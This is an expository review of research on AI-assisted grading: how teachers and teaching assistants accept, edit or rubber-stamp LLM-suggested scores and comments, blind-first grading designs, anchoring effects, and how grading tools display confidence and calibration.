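Lu and colleagues randomly split the assistants and their class sections into two groups. One group used FeedbackWriter for the first essay while the other used a similar screen without AI, and the groups swapped for the second essay. Together they graded 1,366 drafts, 703 of them with AI suggestions.

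To discourage over-reliance, the designers left the boxes for the final score and feedback empty, so students received a comment only if the grader inserted or wrote it. The yes-or-no judgments, however, were already filled in with the AI's answer, so items the grader skipped looked the same in the log as items they had checked and agreed with.

The assistants kept 88.7 per cent of the AI's judgments and changed 11.3 per cent, or 2,747. (The paper's average of 2.83 changes per essay implies a smaller total of about 1,990, or 8 per cent.) They also wrote 6,121 comments. About half began as AI suggestions and another 22 per cent as comments from earlier semesters. After inserting a suggestion of either kind, assistants edited it further in 18 per cent of cases. They made these edits to tell students where in the essay to revise, to explain why a near miss did not count, or to shorten the comment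 because students skip long ones.

Grading took about as long with the AI as without it, but the average essay received 286 words of feedback instead of 157.

Students also revised better with AI-assisted feedback. Their scores rose by 23 percentage points between drafts, compared with 17 without it. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate a gain of 5 percentage points in the final draft, or about two more rubric items. They report an effect size of 0.50, or half a standard deviation, which would move a median student to about the 70th percentile. The unadjusted final scores differed by less, at 69 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, partly because the AI group's first drafts were slightly worse.

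The study's measure of quality may overstate the tool's benefit. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so an assistant who inserted an AI comment was helping the student satisfy that scorer. Lu and colleagues chose this method partly because the assistants' own scores varied so much. They also had an expert mark 60 essays by hand, and the expert agreed with 84.6 per cent of GPT-4o's judgments. The improvement is therefore probably real, but human scorers might have found a smaller one.

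The better revisions did not detectably improve learning. On an optional quiz after the final draft, students averaged 59 per cent with AI-assisted feedback and 56 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The adjustment held the quality of the final draft constant, which would hide any learning that came from revising better, but by the paper's estimates such learning would have added only about half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each concept.

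### Accepting a comment and accepting a score

A teacher can send an AI's comment and still reject its score. Accepting a comment also requires less agreement with the AI than accepting a score, because many different comments on the same answer may be acceptable. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 AI-written comments and accepted 77.8 per cent without editing them. Half the teachers edited fewer than 6 per cent of their comments, while the tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds.

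Nearly half of the teachers never edited anything, but they may still have read the comments. Some probably reviewed only a few. A teacher who reviewed three comments, with the average 22 per cent chance of editing each one, would leave all three unchanged almost half the time.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* measured whether AI help leads graders to comment at all. The experiment took place in a university machine learning course in autumn 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants graded each submission in Gradescope, a widely used online grading platform, and then clicked the "Done Grading" button. For a random half of the 2,828 submissions, a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini model then appeared. Commenting was optional whether or not a draft appeared.

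| Homework | Submissions that received a comment, no draft shown | Submissions that received a comment, draft shown | Comments that used the draft, when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 50.2% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 25.1% | 78.4% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 35.9% | 43.1% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 20.5% | 33.8% |
| All | 21.7% | 32.5% | 54.2% |

The drafts increased commenting by 10.8 percentage points. Students in both groups rated the comments equally useful, at about 3.5 out of 5, and the assistants spent no less time per character. Assistants used 54 per cent of the drafts on submissions where they chose to comment, but about 18 per cent of all the drafts that appeared.

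By the end of the semester, assistants were commenting much less, with or without a draft, and some blamed their growing workload. A busy assistant who ignored the AI in this course left no comment, but when a suggested score is already filled in, ignoring it leaves the student with the AI's mark.

The final comments resembled the drafts fairly closely, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* presents this as evidence that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them, but the average included comments that the assistants said they had written without the draft, so a mixture of copied and independent comments could produce the same figure. Graduate assistants used the draft for 82 per cent of their comments, with a similarity of 0.76, while undergraduates used it for 41 per cent, with a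 similarity of 0.51. Yet the graduates rated the drafts as less useful. They commented on far fewer submissions, so many of the drafts they rated may have been for answers on which they had nothing to add.

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined scores separately from comments. They had a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a language model independently grade 30 answers to a five-part proof question. The two humans chose the same rubric category for the quality of the solution 87 per cent of the time. The model's choice matched the graduate's 67 per cent of the time and the undergraduate's 63 per cent. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the humans agreed with each other on 93 per cent of answers and with the model on 33 per cent.

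When the two humans disagreed, it was usually because one had missed an error. The model often found the same errors as the humans but penalised them more heavily. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes marked down a proof because it differed from the instructor's solution. The study used o3-mini, an older model, but newer models can also grade severely, as Alexander found with student data science projects.

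The proof-grading model's comments did better than its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other assistants to rank anonymous feedback on the same answers. Where both human graders had left comments, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, the graduates' in 25 and the undergraduates' in 15. In the remaining 13, the assistant preferred to write a new comment. But the model's feedback came last 23 times, and where neither human had commented, a narrow majority preferred to write a new comment. The assistants found the model's comments useful for serious errors but too long for proofs that were already correct.

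In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 schoolteachers in Washington state who volunteered for a 2025 pilot of a platform called Colleague AI. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI typically graded 92 per cent of the submitted work. Either teachers or students could start the grading, so this figure measures how much they used the feature. It doesn't show how often teachers accepted the AI's scores, because the logs did not track whether a teacher later changed them.

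The teachers liked the AI's comments as a quick first draft but distrusted its marks. One said that it had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same ten-point assessment. Others complained that it took off marks for things outside the rubric. Among the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57 per cent found the comments clear and usable, 24 per cent found them vague or unhelpful, and 18 per cent found them incorrect or misleading.

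### Time saved and mistakes that get through

Large time savings can mean the grader has stopped doing something important. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper at the SIGCSE 2026 conference on computing education, four teaching assistants graded the work of 166 students in an introductory computer science course. They took 40 per cent less time with an AI grader than with Gradescope, saving 48 per cent on exams and 25 per cent on quizzes.

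Over three exams and six quizzes, successful regrade requests rose fivefold, from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The researchers call the increase negligible, and it is small in absolute terms. But regrade requests are a poor measure of accuracy, because students have little reason to report a generous mark and may not notice or contest a harsh one. Unchallenged errors could therefore have risen more than successful requests did.

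*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller reduction in grading time on short, low-stakes tests at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the AI. For each answer, GPT-5.1 produced five separate scores, and the graders saw all five, the model's reasoning and a suggested score equal to the highest. They had to accept or overrule the suggested score. Grading with the AI took 23 per cent less time on average, though the range of uncertainty is 1 to 41 per cent.

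Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the biggest figure in *Pensieve Grader*, a 65 per cent cut in grading time without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They were evaluating their own company's product, and the company has an interest in such a result. They also report that the product has graded more than 300,000 responses at over 20 institutions, but this scale of use does not make the estimate more reliable.

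The two tools that mainly helped graders write comments saved no measurable time. This may be because they encouraged graders to do work they would otherwise have skipped, whereas a suggested score replaces some of the work of deciding the mark. If so, whether the grader still reads the answer matters most with the tools that save the most time.

### Careful checking or rubber-stamping

A high acceptance rate can come from a good AI or from an inattentive grader. If 95 per cent of suggested scores are right, a grader who corrects every error and changes nothing else will accept 95 per cent of them, only five percentage points less than a grader who approves everything unread. Two graders can also have the same acceptance rate even if only one of them is catching the errors.

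Graders may leave an AI suggestion unchanged without judging whether it is right. FeedbackWriter let assistants correct the sentences that the AI had highlighted as evidence, and they did so 11 times in 703 essays. In interviews, they said they saw little point in correcting the highlights, which did not affect the score or the student's feedback. The small number of corrections is therefore weak evidence that the highlights were accurate.

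Assistants using FeedbackWriter reversed about 13 per cent of the AI's judgments on the first essay and only 2 per cent on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they had refined with the instructors. That is plausible, but the groups had swapped by the second essay, so different assistants were using the AI, and they may have checked it less carefully.

Telling these explanations apart requires independent marks, which the expert provided for 60 of the essays. By the expert's standard, about 15 per cent of the AI's judgments were wrong, and the assistants changed about 11 per cent. Even if every change was correct, about 4 per cent of all judgments stayed wrong, which is more than a quarter of the AI's errors. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and on a sample that was not limited to essays graded with AI. It suggests that the assistants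 did check the AI's judgments but still missed many errors.

The assistants said in interviews that they made their own judgment before looking at the AI's. They also found its mistakes easy to spot because it was usually too strict, and one worried that if the AI was too generous, "I might skip over something." In the Greek experiment, by contrast, teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought it came from an AI. The assistants may have noticed harsh errors more easily because they had a specific requirement and the relevant sentences in front of them, but the interviews don't show how many they missed.

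Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7 per cent agreement as support for using GPT-4o to score the essays. But the assistants had seen the AI's answers, so their agreement was not independent. Seeing those answers may also explain why the assistants' scores varied less from one another when they used FeedbackWriter, though they may instead have applied the rubric better.

Graders in the Brussels study worked both with and without the AI. Without it, their marks typically differed from GPT-5.1's by one point. When they could see its score, the typical difference was smaller, but the average difference hardly changed because about 3 per cent of the marks were very far apart. The graders seem to have accepted small differences but overruled the model when it was badly wrong. On one question, both graders applied a requirement missing from the written marking key, and one of them had a kappa of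 only 0.50 with the model, which would be unlikely if the graders were accepting all its scores without checking them.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is consistent with anchoring. The study had no reference mark, so it cannot show whether the graders were right to accept the small differences, or how many large errors they missed. As a further safeguard during the course, teaching assistants graded a random subset without seeing the AI's marks.

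The Gradescope experiment shows that graders working alone miss things. After reading the AI's draft comment, assistants said they would have given a lower mark in 3.9 per cent of cases. Several said the draft had caught an error they had overlooked, and one admitted to sometimes getting lazy with long answers that looked correct overall. The assistants never saw a suggested score, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to one.

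### Defaults and one-click approval

When a grader is busy or distracted, the student receives whatever the default lets through. FeedbackWriter used two defaults on the same screen. The AI's judgments stood unless assistants changed them, while its comments were left out unless assistants clicked to insert them. Assistants kept nearly nine in ten of the judgments but inserted only about one in eight of the comments. Much of this difference would have arisen anyway, because graders do not want to comment on all 35 items. Assistants working without AI left about seven comments on a first draft. None of these studies gave graders the same suggestions with different defaults, which would be a fair test of the default's effect.

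*I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes the most permissive default, in which an assistant can grade work and return it to students automatically, including work handed in late. Swanson, an engineering teacher in the United States, built the assistant after two days of field trips in 2024 left about 450 assignments to grade. A student later mentioned how much an encouraging comment that Swanson had neither written nor seen had helped. The comment had prompted the student to redo the assignment.

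Although the feedback was accurate and had helped the student, Swanson felt that students should not receive judgments their teacher had not made, and removed automatic return in April 2026. The tool now places every proposed grade and comment on a dashboard, where the teacher can edit, reject or return them. This is one teacher's account of a self-built product, and it includes no figures on how often the review changes a grade.

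Requiring graders to approve AI suggestions does not ensure that they review them carefully. Adamante, from a commercial grading tool also called CoGrader, told Edutopia that teachers should read the tool's comments carefully instead of quickly clicking "approve". Bulk approval makes careless review harder to detect, because when an evaluator accepts a batch of high-confidence scores in OASIS, the platform can record a human decision for every script even if the evaluator opened none.

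Students sometimes catch errors that the reviewer misses. Swanson's tool has occasionally deducted marks for work that was too faint to read or lay outside a cropped screenshot, and the students asked for the marks back. Swanson finds that students challenge the AI much more readily than they would challenge a teacher. Telling them when an AI has proposed their grade is therefore useful, although it will do little to uncover marks that are too high.

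## Grading before seeing the AI's score

In blind-first grading, the software shows the AI's suggested score only after the grader has entered a mark. This makes it harder to approve the suggestion without reading the answer.

The grader reads the answer against the rubric and enters a first mark, say 11 out of 20, before seeing anything from the AI. The software locks that mark and then shows the AI's suggested score of 14. The grader either keeps 11 as the final mark or enters a different one, and the software stores the first mark, the suggested score and the final mark together. The AI's comments, highlights and warning flags also have to stay hidden until the first mark is in, because a grader could guess the score from them.

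Grading before seeing the AI's score protects the grader's independent judgment and leaves a record of both that judgment and how much the grader changed the mark after seeing the score. Two marks made separately also share fewer errors, so comparing or combining them is more useful.

Grading before seeing the AI's score loses most of the time that an assistant can save, because the grader does all the work of marking without help and then has a second decision to make. The safeguard is also easy to bypass, since a grader in a hurry can enter any plausible score to see the AI's.

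### Fellowship applications in Ghana

The most detailed field test of grading before seeing the AI's score comes from recruitment, where the evaluators' task closely resembled essay grading. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied a Ghanaian non-profit that places university graduates in disadvantaged rural schools for two years. Each of 697 applicants wrote six essays, on questions such as what an excellent education is and how they had overcome a challenge. Evaluators marked each essay from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric, and applicants with a total of at least 18 out of 30 were invited to a day of in-person assessment.

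GPT-4 also marked every essay, using the same rubric with some added guidance. For 328 randomly chosen applications, the evaluators entered a mark for each essay, saw GPT-4's mark on the next screen beside the essay and the rubric, and then entered a final mark. They marked the other 369 applications without help, and a second random draw decided whether the evaluators' marks (194 applications) or GPT-4's (175) would count.

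The people who ran the assessment day had not marked the essays and did not know which pipeline a candidate had come through. They offered a fellowship to everyone who averaged at least 50 out of 100 across a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview.

| | Human only | Human with AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Average total mark (out of 30) | 17.7 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
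| Reached the cut-off of 18 | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended the assessment day | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted the offer | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After adjustment for differences between applicants and between evaluators, AI-only selection raised offers by 17.4 percentage points (84 per cent) and hires by 10.9 points (73 per cent) compared with humans alone. Giving the evaluators the same AI as an assistant raised offers by 4.9 points and hires by 1.9, but neither gain was statistically significant.

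The assistant helped so little because the evaluators mostly kept their own marks. Their first marks matched GPT-4's on 36 per cent of essays, were lower on 56 per cent and were higher on 8 per cent. When the marks differed, evaluators changed theirs only 28.5 per cent of the time, usually by a single point, and their final mark still differed from GPT-4's 81 per cent of the time. The published averages imply a weight of advice of roughly 0.2, meaning evaluators moved about a fifth of the way towards GPT-4's mark. By contrast, when senior examiners in England could see an earlier mark while reading, the gap between that mark and their own shrank by about two-thirds. That earlier mark came from a trained colleague, so the order of the steps may explain only part of the difference between the two results.

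Evaluators were much more willing to lower a mark than to raise one. They revised 62 per cent of their marks when GPT-4's mark was lower and 23 per cent when it was higher. This resembles the Greek teachers' tolerance of harsh marks from an AI, but it has a more reasonable explanation. GPT-4 usually graded more generously than the evaluators did, so a low mark from it was stronger evidence of a problem with the essay.

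### Independent marks and independent errors

Blind-first marking worked as intended, because the evaluators formed their own judgments and kept them. But they also kept their mistaken judgments, so if GPT-4 was the better judge of these applicants, much of its help was wasted. The evaluators probably made many mistakes, since when a second evaluator marked a sample of the applications, the two gave the same mark on only 44 per cent of essays. GPT-4 repeated its own mark about 79 per cent of the time, although consistent marks can still be wrong.

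GPT-4's advantage came partly from leniency. It passed 93 per cent of applicants to the assessment day, while the evaluators passed 59 per cent. If its candidates had then attended and succeeded at the same rates as the evaluators' candidates, 32 per cent of applicants would have received offers. In fact 39 per cent did, compared with 21 per cent under human grading alone, so leniency could account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. The organisation might have achieved much of this gain by lowering the cut-off for human marks, if it could afford the extra interviews.

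GPT-4 also seems to have ranked the applicants better. Among the 50 highest-scoring applicants in each pipeline, those whom GPT-4 had marked were 17 percentage points more likely to receive an offer. GPT-4's marks in the AI-only pipeline had a correlation of 0.35 with assessment-day results, compared with 0.07 for the evaluators' marks in the human-only pipeline. But the evaluators had already excluded two-fifths of their applicants, and cutting off the bottom of a range usually weakens a correlation. Awuah and colleagues also directly compared both sets of marks for the 247 candidates who attended. GPT-4's marks predicted the results more strongly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

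Hiring success also doesn't show whether a grade was correct. An essay can deserve a 2 under the rubric even if its writer later gives an excellent mock lesson. If careful marks predict assessment day results poorly, the rubric may be flawed. No expert panel judged which essay marks were right, so the experiment cannot show whether the evaluators or GPT-4 applied the criteria better. The experiment also used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and evaluators might respond differently to a current model.

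Evaluators may also have known or valued something that the outcome did not measure. Detection software classified 45 per cent of the essays as AI-written. GPT-4 marked these essays 0.45 points higher than the rest, while the evaluators marked them 0.28 points higher. When the evaluators could see GPT-4's mark, they gave a different one to about 58 per cent of the essays flagged as AI-written and 50 per cent of the others. The rubric did not mention AI use, but an evaluator could reasonably think that an essay about personal motivation should be the applicant's own work.

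That preference seems to have made the organisation lose good candidates. For applications that the detection software classified as entirely AI-written, the offer rate with AI-assisted selection was about the same as with humans alone, and far lower than with AI alone. For the others, the difference between assisted and AI-only selection could have been due to chance. Applicants chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an assessment day might not reveal a lack of effort or candour. Similarly, if a teacher wants to penalise undeclared AI writing but the rubric doesn't include the penalty, a student's mark depends on whether the grader happens to suspect something.

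### Reasons, time and the expectation of help

For half of the assisted applications, the evaluators also saw a short rationale in which GPT-4 explained why it had chosen its mark over the ones just above and below. They followed GPT-4 more often when they saw a rationale, but only on essays that the applicants appeared to have written themselves. Awuah and colleagues suggest that evaluators who suspected AI authorship disregarded the rationale because it made it obvious that GPT-4 had ignored this. This is speculation about a difference between subgroups, and following GPT-4 more often doesn't necessarily mean marking more accurately.

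The evaluators took longer with assistance, averaging 192 seconds per essay compared with 170 without it. They spent most of the extra time on essays where their mark differed from the AI's, which suggests that they reconsidered some of those essays, even though they seldom changed their marks.

Before reading an application's first essay, the evaluators learned whether they would see GPT-4's marks after entering their own. When they expected to see them, they spent 10 to 14 per cent less time reading an essay before entering their first mark. Blind-first grading therefore hid the AI's mark during the first reading but did not keep the evaluators' effort constant.

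The shorter reading had little visible effect on the marks. First marks averaged 3.02 when evaluators expected help and 2.96 when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance given that each applicant contributed six essays. The first marks also matched GPT-4's equally often in both cases. A hastier reading could still have made individual marks less reliable without changing the average.

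### Experiments on the order of advice

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned teachers to see an AI's score before or after marking student work. The closest comparison involving experts is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

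The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often, on 89 per cent of findings compared with 91 per cent for those who saw its answers from the start. Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so the cases where the AI reported a problem are more informative. In those cases, the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported the same problem 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered first. The gap was widest for non-urgent findings and almost disappeared for those that could threaten the animal's life.

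Answering first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, when the AI was right, radiologists who answered first were 94 per cent accurate, and those who saw the AI immediately were 96 per cent accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent. These differences are uncertain because the study had 19 participants, but they suggest that answering first may weaken the influence of both good and bad advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so weakening its influence brought no net benefit.

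Participants who answered first also found the AI helpful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. When they saw a problem that the AI had not reported, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent in the other group. They may have doubted themselves less when the AI's answer differed from theirs because they had already committed to an answer.

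The extra step added no measurable time. The average was about 190 seconds per image in both groups, although individuals varied greatly. A radiologist has to examine the X-ray whether or not the AI's conclusions are visible, and the same should hold for a teacher who reads every answer in full. Blind-first grading takes much longer where a visible score would have let the teacher read less, but saving time that way is itself a concern.

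Asking graders to score work before they see the AI's score is what designers call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such features in an online experiment, with 199 people in the analysis. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. One feature made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

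| Help available | Identified the right ingredient, all questions | Identified the right ingredient, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the result does not show that answering first works better than a delay or a button. Forcing helped participants who said they enjoyed demanding thought choose the best substitution more often when the AI was wrong, but the improvement among the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst on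 the AI's errors, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing an interface.

Earlier experiments with lay participants gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved predictions, and one of Fogliato's own in which the order made no difference.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working through a case themselves. Average scores were 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with the AI second, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both groups beat the 75 per cent that physicians reached with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. As with the X-rays, the AI was at least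 as good as the people it advised, which favours showing its answer early.

A grading system could easily repeat a flaw in the trial. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted the case and their own answers into the chat. The instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently first, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that it relied on the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about the same influence. An AI that has seen a teacher's mark of 11 may propose 12 instead of the 14 it would otherwise have proposed, and the teacher will take the small gap as confirmation. Blind-first software should therefore generate its score without access to the teacher's mark.

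### Whether the first mark becomes an anchor

A grader who has written down a score of 11 may be reluctant to change it. People who answer before seeing an AI's advice tend to keep their answer, but the strength of this tendency varies widely.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of decisions between two options, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of fake videos. People switched 34 per cent of the time when the AI correctly disagreed with their first answer, and kept their answer 80 per cent of the time when it wrongly disagreed. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists in hormone disorders diagnosed difficult cases and then reconsidered with an AI's analysis. These specialists were more willing to change their answers.

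| Study | Cases counted | How often people moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Every disagreement with the AI | 5% |
| Awuah and colleagues | Every disagreement with the AI | 28.5%, often only part of the way |
| Berger and colleagues | AI disagreed and was right | 34% |
| Huang and colleagues | First diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was different | 35–47%, to the right diagnosis |

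Low rates of revision do not prove anchoring, since a person may have good grounds for the first answer. A comparison by Berger and colleagues is more suggestive. On the disputed cases where the AI was right, a second person who had seen neither answer agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the first person switched to it. Part of that difference is selection, because the first person had by definition misjudged the case. The second person also rejected only 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, fewer than the first person did, so commitment to a first answer protects correct judgments as well as mistaken ones.

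A randomised trial on academic peer review tested for anchoring more directly. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, asked 108 computer science researchers to review a paper the team had invented. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method clearly improved on earlier results. The other half saw the animation frozen on a frame that showed almost no improvement. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

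If reviewers had anchored to their first scores, their revised scores should have been lower than those of reviewers who saw the working graph from the start. On the quality of the paper's evidence, marked from 1 to 4, the revising reviewers' average rose from 1.91 to 2.39, compared with 2.35 in the comparison group. On the overall score out of 10, it rose from 5.52 to 5.91, compared with 6.04. Neither difference between the groups' final scores was statistically significant. The trial was too small to exclude a moderate anchoring effect, but it shows that experts can abandon a recorded score when they have a clear reason.

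A suggested score rarely gives a grader such a clear reason to change their own. The reviewers received new facts and could blame the computer for their first score. A teacher who sees a 14 receives another opinion about the same answer, and moving towards it may mean admitting an oversight. Still, an opinion alone can have some effect. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47 per cent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. In Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, participants estimated companies' credit ratings and then saw an AI's estimate. They were more likely to adjust when the gap was larger, but they remained strongly anchored to their first estimates. They relied less on those estimates when they could also see the company's rating from the previous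 year.

For grading, this suggests that the second screen should give the teacher something to check, such as a sentence they may have missed. Pointing to such a sentence is closer to the reviewers' repaired graph than showing a bare number is. However, the rationales in Ghana had only a limited effect, and they explained the AI's mark without showing that the evaluator had made a mistake.

### Cheaper variants

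A teacher who needs six minutes to mark an answer alone would take ten hours to mark 100. The 23 per cent saving from the Brussels mathematics study would cut this to 7.7 hours if the AI's scores were visible from the start. The slowdown in Ghana would raise it to 11.3 hours if every answer were graded blind first. Grading a random fifth of the answers blind first, with suggestions visible on the rest, would take about 8.4 hours. The tasks were too different for these figures to be a forecast, but the figures show why a school might prefer to use blind-first grading only on a sample.

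A random sample shows how the teacher's independent marks differ from the AI's, including whether the AI is generally too harsh or too generous. It doesn't ensure that the teacher reads the other 80 answers. Teachers also know which answers have no AI score and may read those more carefully, as the evaluators in Ghana read more slowly when they knew they would get no help. The Brussels course used a version of this safeguard, but the study did not test whether it made graders more careful with the other answers.

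Another option is to grade one criterion blind. On a history essay, the teacher could mark the quality of the argument before seeing anything from the AI, since even a high mark for presentation could influence that judgment. The teacher would then review the AI's proposed marks for referencing and presentation. The argument suits blind grading because it needs the most interpretation and the teacher has to read the essay to judge it. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

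Fogliato and colleagues propose further variants for future research. The system could choose the order case by case according to the AI's confidence, or ask experts to revisit only their disagreements with the AI later. It could also show the AI's conclusions immediately but require anyone who rejects a confident one to explain why in writing. That last rule might suit radiology, where missing a finding can be dangerous, but in grading it would make accepting the AI's score the easier choice.

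The button and the 30-second delay in the meal experiment are simpler to build than a system that requires graders to enter a mark before seeing the AI's score. But Buçinca and colleagues tested them only on lay participants, and neither records a first mark that someone could check later.

A school could also withhold the AI's score altogether and show only its comments after the teacher has finished marking, as in the Gradescope experiment. Graders in that experiment said a draft comment would occasionally have led them to lower a mark, but the experiment did not establish whether the lower marks would have been more accurate.

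## Showing the grader the AI's uncertainty and reasons

A teacher who sees only a suggested score of 14 out of 20 cannot tell whether the model could easily have produced 11 instead, or which part of the answer earned the marks. Some assistants therefore show how uncertain the model is, using a percentage, a range of marks or the results of several runs. Others give reasons, such as highlighted passages, a written rationale or a separate judgment on each line of the rubric. Any of these could help the teacher find a wrong score, but they can also make one look trustworthy.

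### How software estimates confidence

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence figure from language models that decided, yes or no, whether a student's answer met a rubric item. The easiest is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 along with its verdict. The second uses the probabilities the model gives to every possible next word when it generates text. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8, the confidence is 80 per cent. The third method, which takes the most computation, runs the model several times and counts the verdicts, which can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Four matching verdicts out of five also give 80 per cent.

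A single percentage does not show how far off a score might be. Suppose a model gives two answers 14 out of 20, each with 50 per cent confidence. For the first answer, the remaining probability is split between 13 and 15. For the second, it is all on 6, because the student crossed out a paragraph and the model cannot determine whether it counts. Displaying the ranges "13 to 15" and "6 to 14" would make it obvious that the second answer needs a person's attention far more.

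The meaning of a percentage also depends on how many marks are available. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a grading system for a master's course in data mining, gives an example of an answer graded 1 out of 3 with a confidence of 0.34. If only whole marks are possible, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so 0.34 is very low. On an essay marked out of 20, the same figure for one exact mark could be quite high.

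A grader who sees several runs, as graders in the Brussels mathematics study did, can tell how much the results vary. Wide variation is a good reason to reread the answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In Vasquez Ferrer's tests, all five runs agreed on 89.5 per cent of judgments. Confidence measured by agreement between runs therefore averaged about 97 per cent, but the verdicts were right only about 74 per cent of the time.

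With handwritten work, the model may also misread the handwriting. Yang and colleagues' Pensieve platform gives one confidence label to its transcription and another to the grade. Separate labels make sense because a model that misreads a cube root as a multiplication by three could then grade an answer the student never wrote with very high confidence.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant labels 100 suggested scores "90 per cent sure", and 75 of them are right. A teacher who trusts the label and accepts them all expects 10 errors but lets through 25. If the assistant is underconfident instead, the teacher spends time checking scores that were correct.

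Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the scores into groups with similar confidence and measure the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of scores in group b and n is the total. The gap in the example is 0.15. If the assistant also labelled 50 scores "60 per cent sure" and 35 of those were right, that group's gap would be 0.10. The error across all 150 scores would be (100/150) × 0.15 + (50/150) × 0.10, or about 0.13.

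A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still not help the teacher. An assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time and always displays "75 per cent sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the teacher cannot tell from that figure which scores to check. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

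The table averages the results for the four larger models in the study across three collections of science answers.

| Source of the confidence figure | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Probabilities inside the model | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Asking the model how confident it was gave the best-calibrated figures at a fifth of the cost of repeated runs, but none of the methods identified errors well. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average calibration error of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.67. This AUC means that if a teacher compared one of its right judgments with one of its wrong ones, the wrong one would have the higher confidence score about a third of the time. All seven models in the study were open-weight, and the leading commercial models may do better.

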